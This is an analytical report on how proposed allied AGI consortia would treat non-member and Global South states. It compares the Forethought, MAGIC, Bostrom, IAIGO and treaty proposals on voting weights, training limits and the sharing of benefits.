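# Representation of Non-Member and Global South States in an Allied AGI Consortium

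## What an allied AGI consortium is and whom it leaves out

An allied AGI consortium is a proposed project in which several allied governments, with the United States as the largest partner, would own and oversee the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means an AI system able to do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people can do, though exact definitions vary. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses a strict definition, which also requires the system to do the work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

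No allied AGI consortium exists. The idea appears in a handful of papers, and Forethought, a research organisation that has drafted treaty text, says it does not currently plan to pursue this line of research. It published its work because it thought political sentiment could change suddenly and that someone should have thought about the design by then.

In these plans, a founding member is a state that negotiates the consortium's treaty and holds rights that later entrants lack. Forethought names nine: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. That leaves 184 of the 193 United Nations members outside the founding group, though some might join later. A non-member is any state that has not joined, whether because the founders kept it out, it could not pay or it declined.

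### Why governments might build AGI together

The simplest argument for a consortium is cost. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) compares AI to particle physics, where accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so governments pooled their funds to build CERN, the European laboratory. Belfield expects AI to follow the same path, with the largest training runs around 2030 requiring hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment.

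The United States also depends on ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, and firms in Japan and South Korea, which dominate the middle of the chip supply chain. Belfield thinks this gives the allies some leverage, since they could withhold supplies and start their own project. He doesn't think the threat is very strong, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States to defend them against China.

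Forethought gives more weight to the concentration of power. A government with sole control of AGI might slide into dictatorship, and partners who feared that outcome would insist on checks. However, including partners would also slow decisions and give more people access to secrets.

Belfield compares an allied project with a private one and a purely national one on seven properties. He ranks the allied project first on five (including legitimacy), second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, and he says the field has no consensus. The choice of alternatives also matters. Forethought adds a UN-led global project to the comparison and judges the allied project less legitimate than that one.

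### The ban on training elsewhere

According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), proposals for an international project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it. Frontier training means training a model with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP for everyone except their consortium. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 had already used about twenty times that much. Forethought's draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP.

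Hausenloy and colleagues argue for the ban because inspecting a finished system comes too late: a model could gain dangerous abilities during training. Forethought's reason is that a project without a close competitor can stop for a few months at a bad moment, which is probably not possible in a close race.

Not every plan includes a ban. Belfield says his partnership would not work by "banning" private developers. Instead, chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. For governments outside it, this seems little different from a ban, since a government that cannot buy the chips cannot train the model. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is an exception to this exclusion. In its scenario, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. *International Agreements to Limit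 Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as one way to end a general halt, but keeps the usual assumption that everyone outside the project remains restricted.

The ban means that the consortium would impose a rule on outsiders as well as decide how generously to treat them. A country outside CERN is free to build its own accelerator, but a country outside an AGI consortium would live under a limit that other governments wrote. Because that country would have signed nothing, the members would enforce the limit through trade. Hausenloy and colleagues would deny non-signatories advanced chips, the designs for them and the equipment to make them, while Forethought would exclude a country that breaks the limit from all AI-related trade. The members could also change the limit. Forethought leaves that to the consortium, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower theirs as algorithms improve.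 Enough money could settle a dispute about generosity, but it is much less clear that it would satisfy a government that wants a hearing on a rule it has to obey.

A fair reply is that most states could not afford frontier training anyway, so the ban denies poor countries something they were never going to buy. Belfield's projection, written in September 2024, puts the cost of a run of 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP at between one and ten billion dollars, and the cost of the computing cluster at roughly ten times that. This reply weakens over time, because Hausenloy and colleagues themselves expect chips to become cheaper and more powerful. If they are right, a fixed limit constrains more countries every year.

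Forethought raises the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government if AI then improves itself fast enough. That assumption is very uncertain, but if it holds, membership in the project would determine who governs.

### What allies do together now

As of late November 2026, the nearest thing to an allied consortium is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine original members and dates the founding declaration to 11 December 2025. Ten states signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists them as the United States, Britain, Australia, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

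These documents refer to "Super Intelligence" throughout. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply* explains that this is simply what the US government has called AI since President Trump signed an order renaming it. The State Department statement, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), proposes five working groups on matters such as innovation policy, adoption and supply-chain security, but none for building a model.

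Other cooperation is narrower. Japan is to pay $500 million of the $1 billion budget of the Genesis Mission, an American programme of AI for science, if CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* relays its agency report correctly. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada agreed in October to share information on frontier AI risks and to explore coordinated evaluations. Nobody in these arrangements has agreed to train AGI jointly or to stop others from training it.

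At least one early advocate, Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC paper, now emphasises prohibiting superintelligence and called on governments to do so in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026).

### Four kinds of outsider

Poor states that cannot invest have the least to bargain with. Most belong to the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which often negotiate together as the Group of 77. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that developing countries struggle to rein in global technology companies on their own and may suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI. Belfield discusses sharing the gains beyond the members in one footnote. His moral argument is that everyone should share the gains because everyone bears some of the risk. His practical argument draws on the Convention on Biological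 Diversity, under which, as he reads it, countries of the Global South gave access to genetic resources in return for benefits. With AI, they might offer training data or help in preventing misuse. He leaves it to further research to determine how much bargaining power this would give them.

Middle-income states such as India, Brazil and Indonesia have large markets and some diplomatic weight, but they do not act as a bloc. Neither India nor Brazil was in the initial Pax Silica group, as NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* noted. India signed about ten weeks after the founding, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026), and by November it was among the ten signatories in San Francisco. In June, the list of members in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI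 footprint* (2026) still did not include Brazil. Indonesia endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a US-led declaration on AI in science, but India did not, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). India's quick entry into Pax Silica is weak evidence that the existing members would give it a share in AGI, because that would require far more of them than a declaration on supply chains.

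Rivals outside the consortium, above all China and Russia, might do damage by racing it or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so Forethought wants non-participants to gain from the arrangement. The plans differ sharply on China. Belfield considers the risk of espionage unacceptable and would exclude China. Forethought would encourage China to join later, presuming that the United States would refuse to have it as a founder. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China championing the project together. The Chinese state press already objects to much less than an AGI consortium. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the declaration's signatories "an exclusive small circle". China has also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

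Some rich states would also be outside the founding group. On Forethought's list, these include France, Switzerland, Singapore and Taiwan. Belfield counts Taiwan's factories as the most important link in the allied chip supply, but Forethought leaves Taiwan out to improve the chance that China will join. Rich states can usually use their wealth to join later. The European Union, Taiwan and Canada began as guests in Pax Silica. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the Commission signed for the EU on 25 June 2026, about six months after the founding.

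Wealth does not guarantee access, however. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, for domestic cybersecurity reasons. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) describes the allies who lost access as collateral damage and says Washington had not seriously considered the effect on them. This is one commentator's interpretation of American motives, but the allies lost access whatever the motives were.

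### The ladder of rights

What could a consortium give a state it leaves out? The options run from no say at all to the power to stop a decision:

- Nothing: the state lives under the training limit and gets neither payment nor a hearing.
- Benefits: the state receives money, access to models or other gains, without any say in decisions.
- Observer status: its delegates may attend meetings, and usually speak, but cannot vote.
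- A shared or designated seat: several states take turns in one board seat, or the board itself picks a state to fill a seat under set criteria.
- A vote in an assembly: the state votes in a body of the whole membership, which may have much less power than the board.
- A blocking vote: the state can stop a decision, alone or with a few others.

The ladder ranks states by influence, which is a poor guide to what they receive, so a government on the second rung could receive more than one on the fifth. Even members may rank low. Belfield considers several voting systems for his partnership but predicts that none will apply. He expects the US government to make the decisions, and the allies to be told and give their opinions. The allies' real protection would be the threat to withdraw their money and chips, which outsiders could not make because they contribute nothing.

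### How votes turn into power

Where states do vote, they may use weighted voting, in which they hold unequal numbers of votes, usually in proportion to what they have invested or how much they use the service. A blocking minority is the smallest share of votes that can stop a decision, and its size depends on the majority the rules require.

Suppose three states share 100 votes. State A has paid the most and holds 55, B holds 30 and C holds 15. Under a simple majority, A can decide every vote alone, so B and C can attend and argue, but their 45 votes never change a result.

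Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal needs 67 votes to pass. A needs the support of either B or C, so C's 15 votes are worth as much to A as B's 30. Blocking a proposal takes 34 votes, which A has alone but B and C have only when they vote together.

If the threshold rises again, to three-quarters, A and B can pass a decision with their combined 85 votes, but A and C cannot with 70. B therefore gains a veto of its own. C still has 15 votes, but they can no longer change any outcome.

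A state's percentage of the votes therefore reveals little about its influence unless the threshold is also known. This applies to any plan that offers outsiders "a share of the votes". In Forethought's Intelsat-for-AGI plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent and could carry most decisions alone, though major ones would require two-thirds. Under all three rules, B and C cannot pass anything that A opposes, so votes of this kind can restrain the leading state (the member with the most AI capability and the most votes) but not direct it.

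One question is whether a consortium that excludes most states loses the right to set rules for them, or at least their belief that it has that right. Another is whether giving those states a voice could constrain the United States. These questions of legitimacy and constraint are separate, because a hundred small votes that never block a decision might make the consortium more legitimate without constraining the United States, while a veto for one rich ally might constrain the United States without giving Nigeria any more say.

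## The case for a small founding group that shares benefits but not votes

Some advocates of a consortium would stop at the second rung of the ladder, where outsiders receive money and access to models but no say in decisions. Forethought has worked out this position in detail, including a draft treaty. It calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. Its core idea is that an international project can deliver most of its benefits if America's partners have real influence over a few decisions and the United States makes the rest. Countries outside the partnership would share in the proceeds as long as they did not train frontier models.

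Forethought presents this as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. They are still worth checking because they determine how much a country such as India or Kenya would get.

### Who would own the project

Five of the nine founders are the English-speaking countries of the Five Eyes, an alliance that already shares sensitive intelligence. The other four are included because the semiconductor industry depends on them. Forethought admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's population, and says it isn't happy about this. But it argues that such a group may be the only feasible alternative to a single nation making every decision.

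The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders together would hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to states in good standing, meaning those that keep to the training limit. The remaining 23 per cent would go on sale in stages to later members, including companies, though only countries could vote. Votes would be allocated by equity, and each country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a representative on the board of governors. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent evenly, which the plan doesn't require, each would hold just under 1.9 per cent, so New Zealand, with about five million people, would have a representative.

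Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and in one version of the plan they would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include how to limit the values developers give the AI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and whom to refuse as a member.

A member that wanted to train a model above the 10^27 FLOP limit would need the consortium's approval. It would also have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research.

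### What good standing brings

To be in good standing, a non-member must verifiably not have tried to train above the limit without permission. It must also not have launched cyber attacks or other aggression against member countries. In return, Forethought would give it:

- a share of the project's equity or profits;
- access to some models through an API, an interface that lets people use a model without holding its weights;
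- the right to trade in products that AI develops;
- a commitment that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty;
- a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, which the draft does not define.

The draft treaty's terms are less generous than those in the summary that precedes it. The summary offers "cheap" API access, while the treaty offers only the ability to purchase access, with no promise of a low price, which would matter to a poor country. Only members could buy frontier chips.

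A country that lost its good standing would lose all these benefits, including AI-related trade. Since AGI could by definition do almost any economically useful work, an embargo on AI-related trade could eventually cover most trade.

The members would also decide which countries are in good standing. That counts as a major decision, so it requires two-thirds of the votes, and the draft includes no appeal for the accused country.

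### A share that probably carries no vote

Forethought never explicitly states whether the reserved 10 per cent carries votes. On a literal reading, it does, because votes are proportional to equity and the reserve is equity held by countries. The stated US vote share of 52 per cent also fits this reading, since it would rise to about 58 per cent (52 out of 90) if the reserve carried no votes. But the 52 per cent figure is loose, because equity held by companies carries no votes.

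The draft treaty's section on governance reserves 10 per cent of the equity for states in good standing, but this share probably carries a dividend without a vote. Forethought lists influence over the project's decisions among the benefits that members receive in addition to everything that non-members in good standing get. If the reserved equity carried votes, non-members would already have some influence. The treaty's list of benefits for non-members also includes "a fraction of the profits" but not equity.

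### What India and Kenya would hold

Half of the reserve goes to countries in equal shares and half by population. A country's share, as a percentage of the whole project, is therefore:

share = 5/N + 5 × (p/P)

Here N is the number of states in good standing, p is the country's population, and P is the total population of all states in good standing.

*The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), a page from the Japanese agricultural research centre JIRCAS, gives the world's population as about 8.3 billion and India's as 1.48 billion. The nine founders have roughly 770 million people, which leaves about 7.5 billion outside the group. Kenya has roughly 58 million.

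If all 184 UN members outside the founding group stay outside and keep to the limit, India receives 1.01 per cent. That is 5/184, or 0.03 per cent, plus 5 × 1.48/7.5, or 0.99 per cent. Kenya receives 0.07 per cent, which is 0.03 plus 0.04.

The phrase "all countries that are in good standing" could also include the founders. Or some states could forfeit their shares, which would enlarge everyone else's. The table also covers both cases, using DataReportal's *Digital 2026* figure of 143.8 million for Russia's population.

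| States sharing the reserve | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| 184 (all but the founders) | 1.01% | 0.07% |
| 193 (founders included) | 0.92% | 0.06% |
| 182 (no founders, China or Russia) | 1.27% | 0.08% |

India's share is almost exactly 1 per cent, the threshold for a board seat. Even in the most favourable case, India would probably get no seat, because investment counts towards the threshold and India would have invested nothing. Kenya would need about fifteen times its share to reach the threshold.

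If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year (a round number for illustration), India would receive about $10 billion, or $7 a person. Kenya would receive about $660 million, or $11 a person. Kenya would receive more per person because population doesn't affect how half the reserve is divided.

The formula is less suited to the purpose Forethought stresses most, which is to give countries a reason not to steal model weights or race the project. China would get about 0.97 per cent and Russia about 0.12 per cent. Neither share looks likely to dissuade a government that thinks it could build AGI itself, so trade access and the sovereignty commitment would have to provide most of the incentive.

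### American consent and speed

The main argument for withholding votes is that the United States would refuse anything more generous. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the companion note with most of the reasoning, gives as its first objection to global democratic governance that the United States would have to give up a lot of power. Pushing hard for such governance might prevent any multilateral project. The US government would then proceed alone, which would carry a higher risk of something like autocracy.

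It is hard to imagine any recent US administration accepting a minority stake. That helps explain the 52 per cent US share, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the 10 per cent reserved for outsiders carries no votes. If outsiders could vote that 10 per cent, the United States would still win every simple-majority vote. On major decisions, the nine founders together hold 67 per cent, just over two-thirds, so outsiders could not block anything the founders agreed on. Their votes would matter only when the founders split. The United States might object even to that, but Forethought has no evidence about how much outside voting it would accept.

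Public opinion may not be the obstacle. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli) reports a survey experiment with more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. International majorities rejected a world government only when the question left its form unspecified and the analysis weighted countries equally. But treaties are signed by governments, and this argument is about one government in particular.

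A small group can also agree faster, which matters if AGI is close. Even for satellites, Intelsat's definitive agreements took four years from the start of negotiations in 1969 to taking effect in 1973, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

That is a good reason to keep the first negotiation small, but it doesn't justify keeping the voting group small permanently. Forethought intends its treaty to be temporary, with definitive arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Outsiders could get votes then, but the draft doesn't specify who would negotiate those arrangements, and amendments need two-thirds of the existing votes. Outsiders would be asking for a say after the members had AGI, when outsiders would have the least to offer in return.

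*The Hopium Wars* objects to an earlier version of the bargain, in which other countries "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits", because the democracies would get their lead by racing to build AGI, which it calls a suicide race. Forethought wants the lead so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments. But its plan would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and it accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, a risk that countries with no vote would also bear.

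### Security

More participants mean more ways for a model to leak. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights, giving each founder a part, and requiring two-thirds of the founders to unlock them, if this is technically feasible. Giving parts to another 184 governments would make theft easier.

A country can vote without holding part of the weights, though. Kenya could vote on whether to lower the training limit, or on whether Brazil is in good standing, without seeing anything secret. Voting on deployment is a harder case, because a sensible voter would want to see the safety test results, which might help someone misuse the model. So the security argument is strong against sharing weights, moderate against a full board seat and weak against a vote on the rules that bind outsiders.

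Excluding countries also creates a security risk. A participant in the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* accepts that limited membership helps contain the technology, but adds that countries inside the project have less incentive to develop frontier AI themselves and perhaps release it openly.

### The fear of authoritarian votes

Forethought also argues that global democratic governance might increase the risk of authoritarianism. It reports that 64 per cent of respondents in a survey of 24 countries approved of having a strong leader or the army run their country, compared with only 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project.

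Those figures don't match the published results. In Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), 31 per cent is the median for all 24 countries, not for the likely members of an AGI project. The 64 per cent figure doesn't appear in the paper. National figures range from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India.

The most likely explanation is that Forethought weighted the average by population, which would give India about two-fifths of the total weight. *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to check this roughly, but only for the question about a strong leader. Median support on that question is 26 per cent, while the population-weighted average is about 48 per cent, or 34 per cent without India. Including support for military rule would raise the weighted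 average, so 64 per cent is plausible for the two questions combined. The 31 per cent for likely members could also be a correct weighted average that happens to equal the published median. Even so, the 64 per cent describes something like a world electorate with India as its largest bloc, which is very different from the typical country in the survey.

The survey is also weak evidence because it asked people how they would like their own country to be run. Majorities in all 24 countries told Wike and colleagues that representative democracy was a good system. Pew Research Center reports that when interviewers asked what would improve democracy at home, Greece, Israel and Spain were the only countries where at least 1 per cent proposed replacing it with something undemocratic. Support for a strong leader was sizeable among the proposed founders too, at 35 per cent in South Korea, 33 per cent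 in Japan and 31 per cent in Britain. And the survey did not cover China or Russia, whose votes presumably worry Forethought most.

A count of governments is a better argument for limiting votes. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, so a council with one vote per country would start with a narrow autocratic majority. But the report also finds that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. It now classes the country as an electoral democracy, which still holds free and fair elections, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* explains. Concern about authoritarian votes therefore applies to the 52 per cent share as well as the 10 per cent share.

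Forethought argues that an AGI project is safer under several governments than under one. A footnote in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* gives a very simplified model in which the leader of any democracy has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If n countries would have to cooperate to do so, the chance that all their leaders want to is 0.2^n, or 0.16 per cent for four countries.

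The model treats the leaders as independent, which is doubtful when democracy is declining in many countries at once. The footnote leaves out that also requiring a fifth state's consent would lower the risk again, to about 0.1 per cent, even if that state's leader had a 60 per cent chance of authoritarian ambitions. On this model, an authoritarian state is dangerous if its votes can help pass a decision, but adds some protection if it can only block one. However, it could use that power to hold up a safety rule until it got something it wanted. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power of any kind, but its model supports only part of that reluctance.

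### Why the votes would be unequal

Forethought rejects giving each country one vote because around 100 small countries would then each have at least a hundred times the voting power per person of the United States, which seems arbitrary. It also rejects giving each person one vote, because a country could then seize control after AGI by multiplying its population, either with digital citizens or with children gestated in artificial wombs and raised by robots. It instead favours votes with weights fixed in advance, but concedes that these weights could become very disproportionate as populations change.

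This is a reasonable case for fixing the weights, but not for basing them on equity, since negotiators could also fix them by population on the day of signing. The plan's equity-based weights are more lopsided than the arrangement Forethought calls arbitrary. Even if the reserve carried votes, an American would have more than 200 times the voting power of an Indian.

### From one ruler to a coalition, and from a coalition to everyone

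The most unusual argument in Forethought's note compares two steps.

Moving from a single ruler to a coalition of democracies raises the number of people represented from one to a hundred million or more, a gain of eight orders of magnitude. Moving from the coalition to all 8 billion people adds only about one more order of magnitude. If the aim is for those who control AGI to hold diverse moral views, the coalition achieves most of the gain.

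Counting in factors of ten makes some sense for a random sample of humanity, because the hundred-millionth person probably adds few views that the others lacked. But nine rich countries are not a random sample. They contain few of the world's Hindus and Muslims and very few of its poorest people. By headcount, they cover about 9 per cent of humanity.

The gain from forming the coalition also depends on the starting point. A US-only project under an elected government would represent 350 million people rather than one. Expanding from there to the nine founders gains only about 0.34 orders of magnitude, while expanding from the founders to everyone gains 1.03. The argument therefore depends on there being a real chance that a US-only project would end up in one person's hands. If that chance is p, and the coalition removes the danger entirely, expanding to the nine founders gains 8.9p + 0.34(1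 − p) on average. This exceeds 1.03 once p passes about 8 per cent, so the 20 per cent in the footnote would be more than enough.

If one accepts the measure, the argument supports having a coalition, but it doesn't show that the second step is worthless. A tenfold gain in representation is worth pursuing unless the attempt endangers the coalition, which depends on what Washington would accept.

Forethought adds that most beings with moral status are future people, animals and digital minds, and that neither arrangement would represent them. Even if that is true, it doesn't justify favoring German voters over Nigerian ones.

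### Whether the promises would last

Non-members would have no votes, so they would depend on the members to keep their promises. Forethought wants non-members to receive major benefits and credible reassurances, because a country that feared a world government might steal model weights, neglect safety or attack data centres. These risks give the members a strong reason to share benefits while the AGI race continues.

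The members' reason to share benefits could disappear once they win. Forethought thinks that if AI improved itself fast enough, the project might be able to disarm every other military power and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Outsiders would then have no threats left to make, and the members could stop sharing benefits at little risk to themselves.

The draft treaty offers outsiders little protection against this, because enforcement is another major decision for the members. Forethought also proposes physical safeguards. Every founder's leadership would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and no founder could unlock the weights alone. But these safeguards protect the founders from the United States, and an outsider would have to rely on a founder to use them on its behalf.

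Kenya might accept the bargain anyway. It cannot afford to train frontier models, so it would give up little for now by keeping to the limit, and even an unreliable dividend is better than none. India would give up more, because it has a better chance of one day training such models itself.

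## The case for letting outsiders join or buy in

Forethought would pay India to stay outside the project. Other writers would rather let India in, because they think an excluded country needs a way to join more than a reserved seat. Hausenloy and colleagues would open the consortium to any country that signs its treaty. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would let foreigners buy shares in the companies that build AGI instead of forming a consortium.

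### Joining by accepting the ban

MAGIC, the plan that Hausenloy and colleagues published in 2023, would put all advanced AI research in one highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Member governments would stop large training runs at home, check that the others were doing the same, and share the benefits. MAGIC is harsher than Forethought's plan because a country that kept to the limit on training runs without signing would receive no benefits.

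It therefore matters a lot whether every country could sign. Hausenloy and colleagues want the founders to make an early and credible promise that all nations can take part, partly because the ban works better when more governments enforce it. They mention no entry fee, and without one, membership would cost Kenya very little. But they also expect the members to support the facility collectively, and they don't explain how the members would divide the cost.

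The first benefits would be scientific results such as new medical treatments. These are easy to share, because passing a discovery on to one more country costs almost nothing. The later benefits, from general-purpose AI, would be harder to share, since running a model uses chips and electricity every time. Hausenloy and colleagues want those later gains distributed equitably but offer no formula for doing so.

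The MAGIC proposal also claims that membership would let countries on the sidelines "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development". It is hard to see how, because the proposal gives no voting rule and no procedure for deciding where to set the training limit. Some gaps are understandable, since it deliberately leaves political feasibility aside, but this one is serious because a country could join MAGIC and have no more say than before.

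Security concerns further limit what outsiders would be offered. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that inclusion may conflict with secrecy, so they propose broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research. The facility would choose scientists for their expertise, after screening them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and would aim for international representation where possible. Researchers elsewhere, even in member countries, would see results only after vetting.

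A country whose scientists all failed the security checks could still be a member. It would enforce the ban and collect benefits but have nobody inside the facility, which is close to what Forethought offers a non-member in good standing. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that such a country would still want to join, for the economic gains and a safer world. They are probably right, but wanting to join doesn't give the country any influence.

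### Who votes in the other open plans

Later proposals are more specific about votes, and they show that a plan can admit nearly everyone while giving most members no power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty would not set up a joint AGI project, but it faces the same membership problem. The coalition would admit as many countries as possible, but an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern it by consensus. The council could invite selected members to join its debates and see sensitive information. Ordinary members would have no vote and pay nothing towards the regular budget.

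In an ordinary member country, any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. An Indian university, for example, would need Beijing's permission to train a mid-sized model in India. Staying out would be worse, because non-members would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions.

Scher and colleagues argue that rules are easier to change quickly when fewer countries have to agree, and that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers. They leave room for more council members, but expect countries to bargain for those places with whatever leverage they have. Such bargaining might help the Netherlands, which has ASML, but it wouldn't help Kenya much.

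*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a UN-based body that would run a joint AGI programme and give every member voting rights. Countries with advanced AI would get 100 base votes each, those in a middle tier 50 and the rest 25. The top tier would get extra votes for its technological contributions and the middle tier for its population. Companies and civil society groups would share another 200 votes, and critical decisions would need two-thirds of all votes.

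Suppose 10 countries are in the top tier, 50 in the middle and 133 in the bottom. Before any extra votes, the bottom tier has 3,325 of 7,025 votes, or 47 per cent, which is more than the one-third needed to block a critical decision. If the upper tiers together received more than 2,950 extra votes, the bottom tier would fall below one-third and could no longer block a decision alone. The influence of poor countries therefore depends on the number of extra votes.

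Christoph also caps any member or coalition at 40 per cent of the votes. Taken literally, this would prevent the body from deciding anything, because every majority is a coalition with more than 40 per cent. If the cap applies only to formal blocs, it is more likely to limit the Group of 77 than the United States, though a bloc with 40 per cent could still block a critical decision.

CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint for a European-led project, starts with a narrower group and suggests that membership tiers could admit more countries later without exposing sensitive technology. The United States is not among the initial members, so the project is not an allied AGI consortium in the usual sense, but the tiers address the same conflict between inclusion and secrecy as MAGIC's compromise.

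| Plan | Who may join | Main terms | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | All nations, if the founders keep their promise | Ban large training runs; security checks for researchers | No rule given |
| Superintelligence treaty (Scher and colleagues) | As many countries as possible | Ban runs above 10^24 FLOP; accept inspections | United States and China at first, each with a veto |
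| IAIGO (Christoph) | States generally, under the UN | Enforce the ban; contribute money and expertise | 100, 50 or 25 base votes, plus extras for the upper tiers |
| CERN for AI (CFG) | EU and EEA states and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada; others perhaps later | Tiers that protect sensitive technology | Member countries keep ultimate control |

### Buying shares in the company

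In Bostrom's model, one or more existing corporations develop AGI, investors from around the world buy their shares, and the host government (probably the United States) regulates them. He describes this as basically the status quo with improvements, and says he isn't highly convinced of it but wants people to compare it with the alternatives. Forethought's plan also puts 23 per cent of the equity up for sale, but only countries could vote their shares, whereas Bostrom would let private investors vote too.

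The model doesn't require a ban on training elsewhere. Bostrom is neutral between several competing companies and a single one, which he calls AGI Corp. If the United States wanted only one, it could refuse licences to the others, restrict the supply of chips and press foreign governments to ban rival projects. Outsiders would then face much the same ban as under a consortium.

Outsiders can own shares without having much voting power. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000, and all three earn profits. Anyone in the world might buy Class A. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with Class C going to founders and other key parties.

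Suppose AGI Corp issues 900 Class A shares, 90 Class B and 10 Class C, with equal profit per share and 11,800 votes in total. Class A holders get 90 per cent of the profits but under 8 per cent of the votes, while Class C holders get 1 per cent of the profits and about 85 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that profits and votes should ideally be spread widely. Still, the host country and the company would choose the share classes, so being "open to foreign investors" could mean giving them almost anything from real influence to only a dividend.

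Bostrom's offer could be much better for a rich rival than Forethought's. He would encourage even China to invest, perhaps with each country's share capped at 20 per cent, whereas Forethought's formula would give China about 1 per cent. He admits that the offer is not currently enough to make rivals abandon their own programmes. The United States would also have to relax its current rules, which let it block foreign investors or restrict their voting rights and access to information.

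### What a shareholder could decide

Shareholders would have some say in how the company develops AGI and which products it sells. Bostrom expects them to care about more than profit, because AGI would affect their lives in many other ways. But the host government could stop the company from developing or selling a model, so both the shareholders and the government would have to agree to anything the company did. Bostrom sees this as an advantage over a government-run project, where only the government has to agree.

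A foreign shareholder could therefore help stop a product but could not ensure its release. If Nigeria owned shares and persuaded the company to sell it a powerful medical model, the US government could still forbid the export. When American export controls cut allies off from Fable 5 in June 2026, owning shares in its developer would not have restored their access.

Shareholders would have even less control over a training ban. Governments would write it, so a vote at AGI Corp's annual meeting would not help a laboratory in Lagos that wanted to train its own model. This is a serious weakness of share ownership if outsiders mainly want a say in the rules that bind them.

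Foreign governments would have other ways to apply pressure. They could regulate AI products at home, bargain with Washington, or sue in American courts if the company neglected a legal duty to benefit the public. As a last resort, a government could seize any of the company's data centres on its territory. Most of these options would work better for India, which has a huge market, than for Kenya.

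### Countries that cannot afford a stake

If AGI Corp were worth $1 trillion (again, a round number for illustration), Kenya would have to pay $700 million for the 0.07 per cent that Forethought would give it for free.

Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but argues that they would probably have even less under an American government project or a privately held American company. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's shareholdings is 0.90 to 0.92. If Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, owned the whole project in equal parts, it would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

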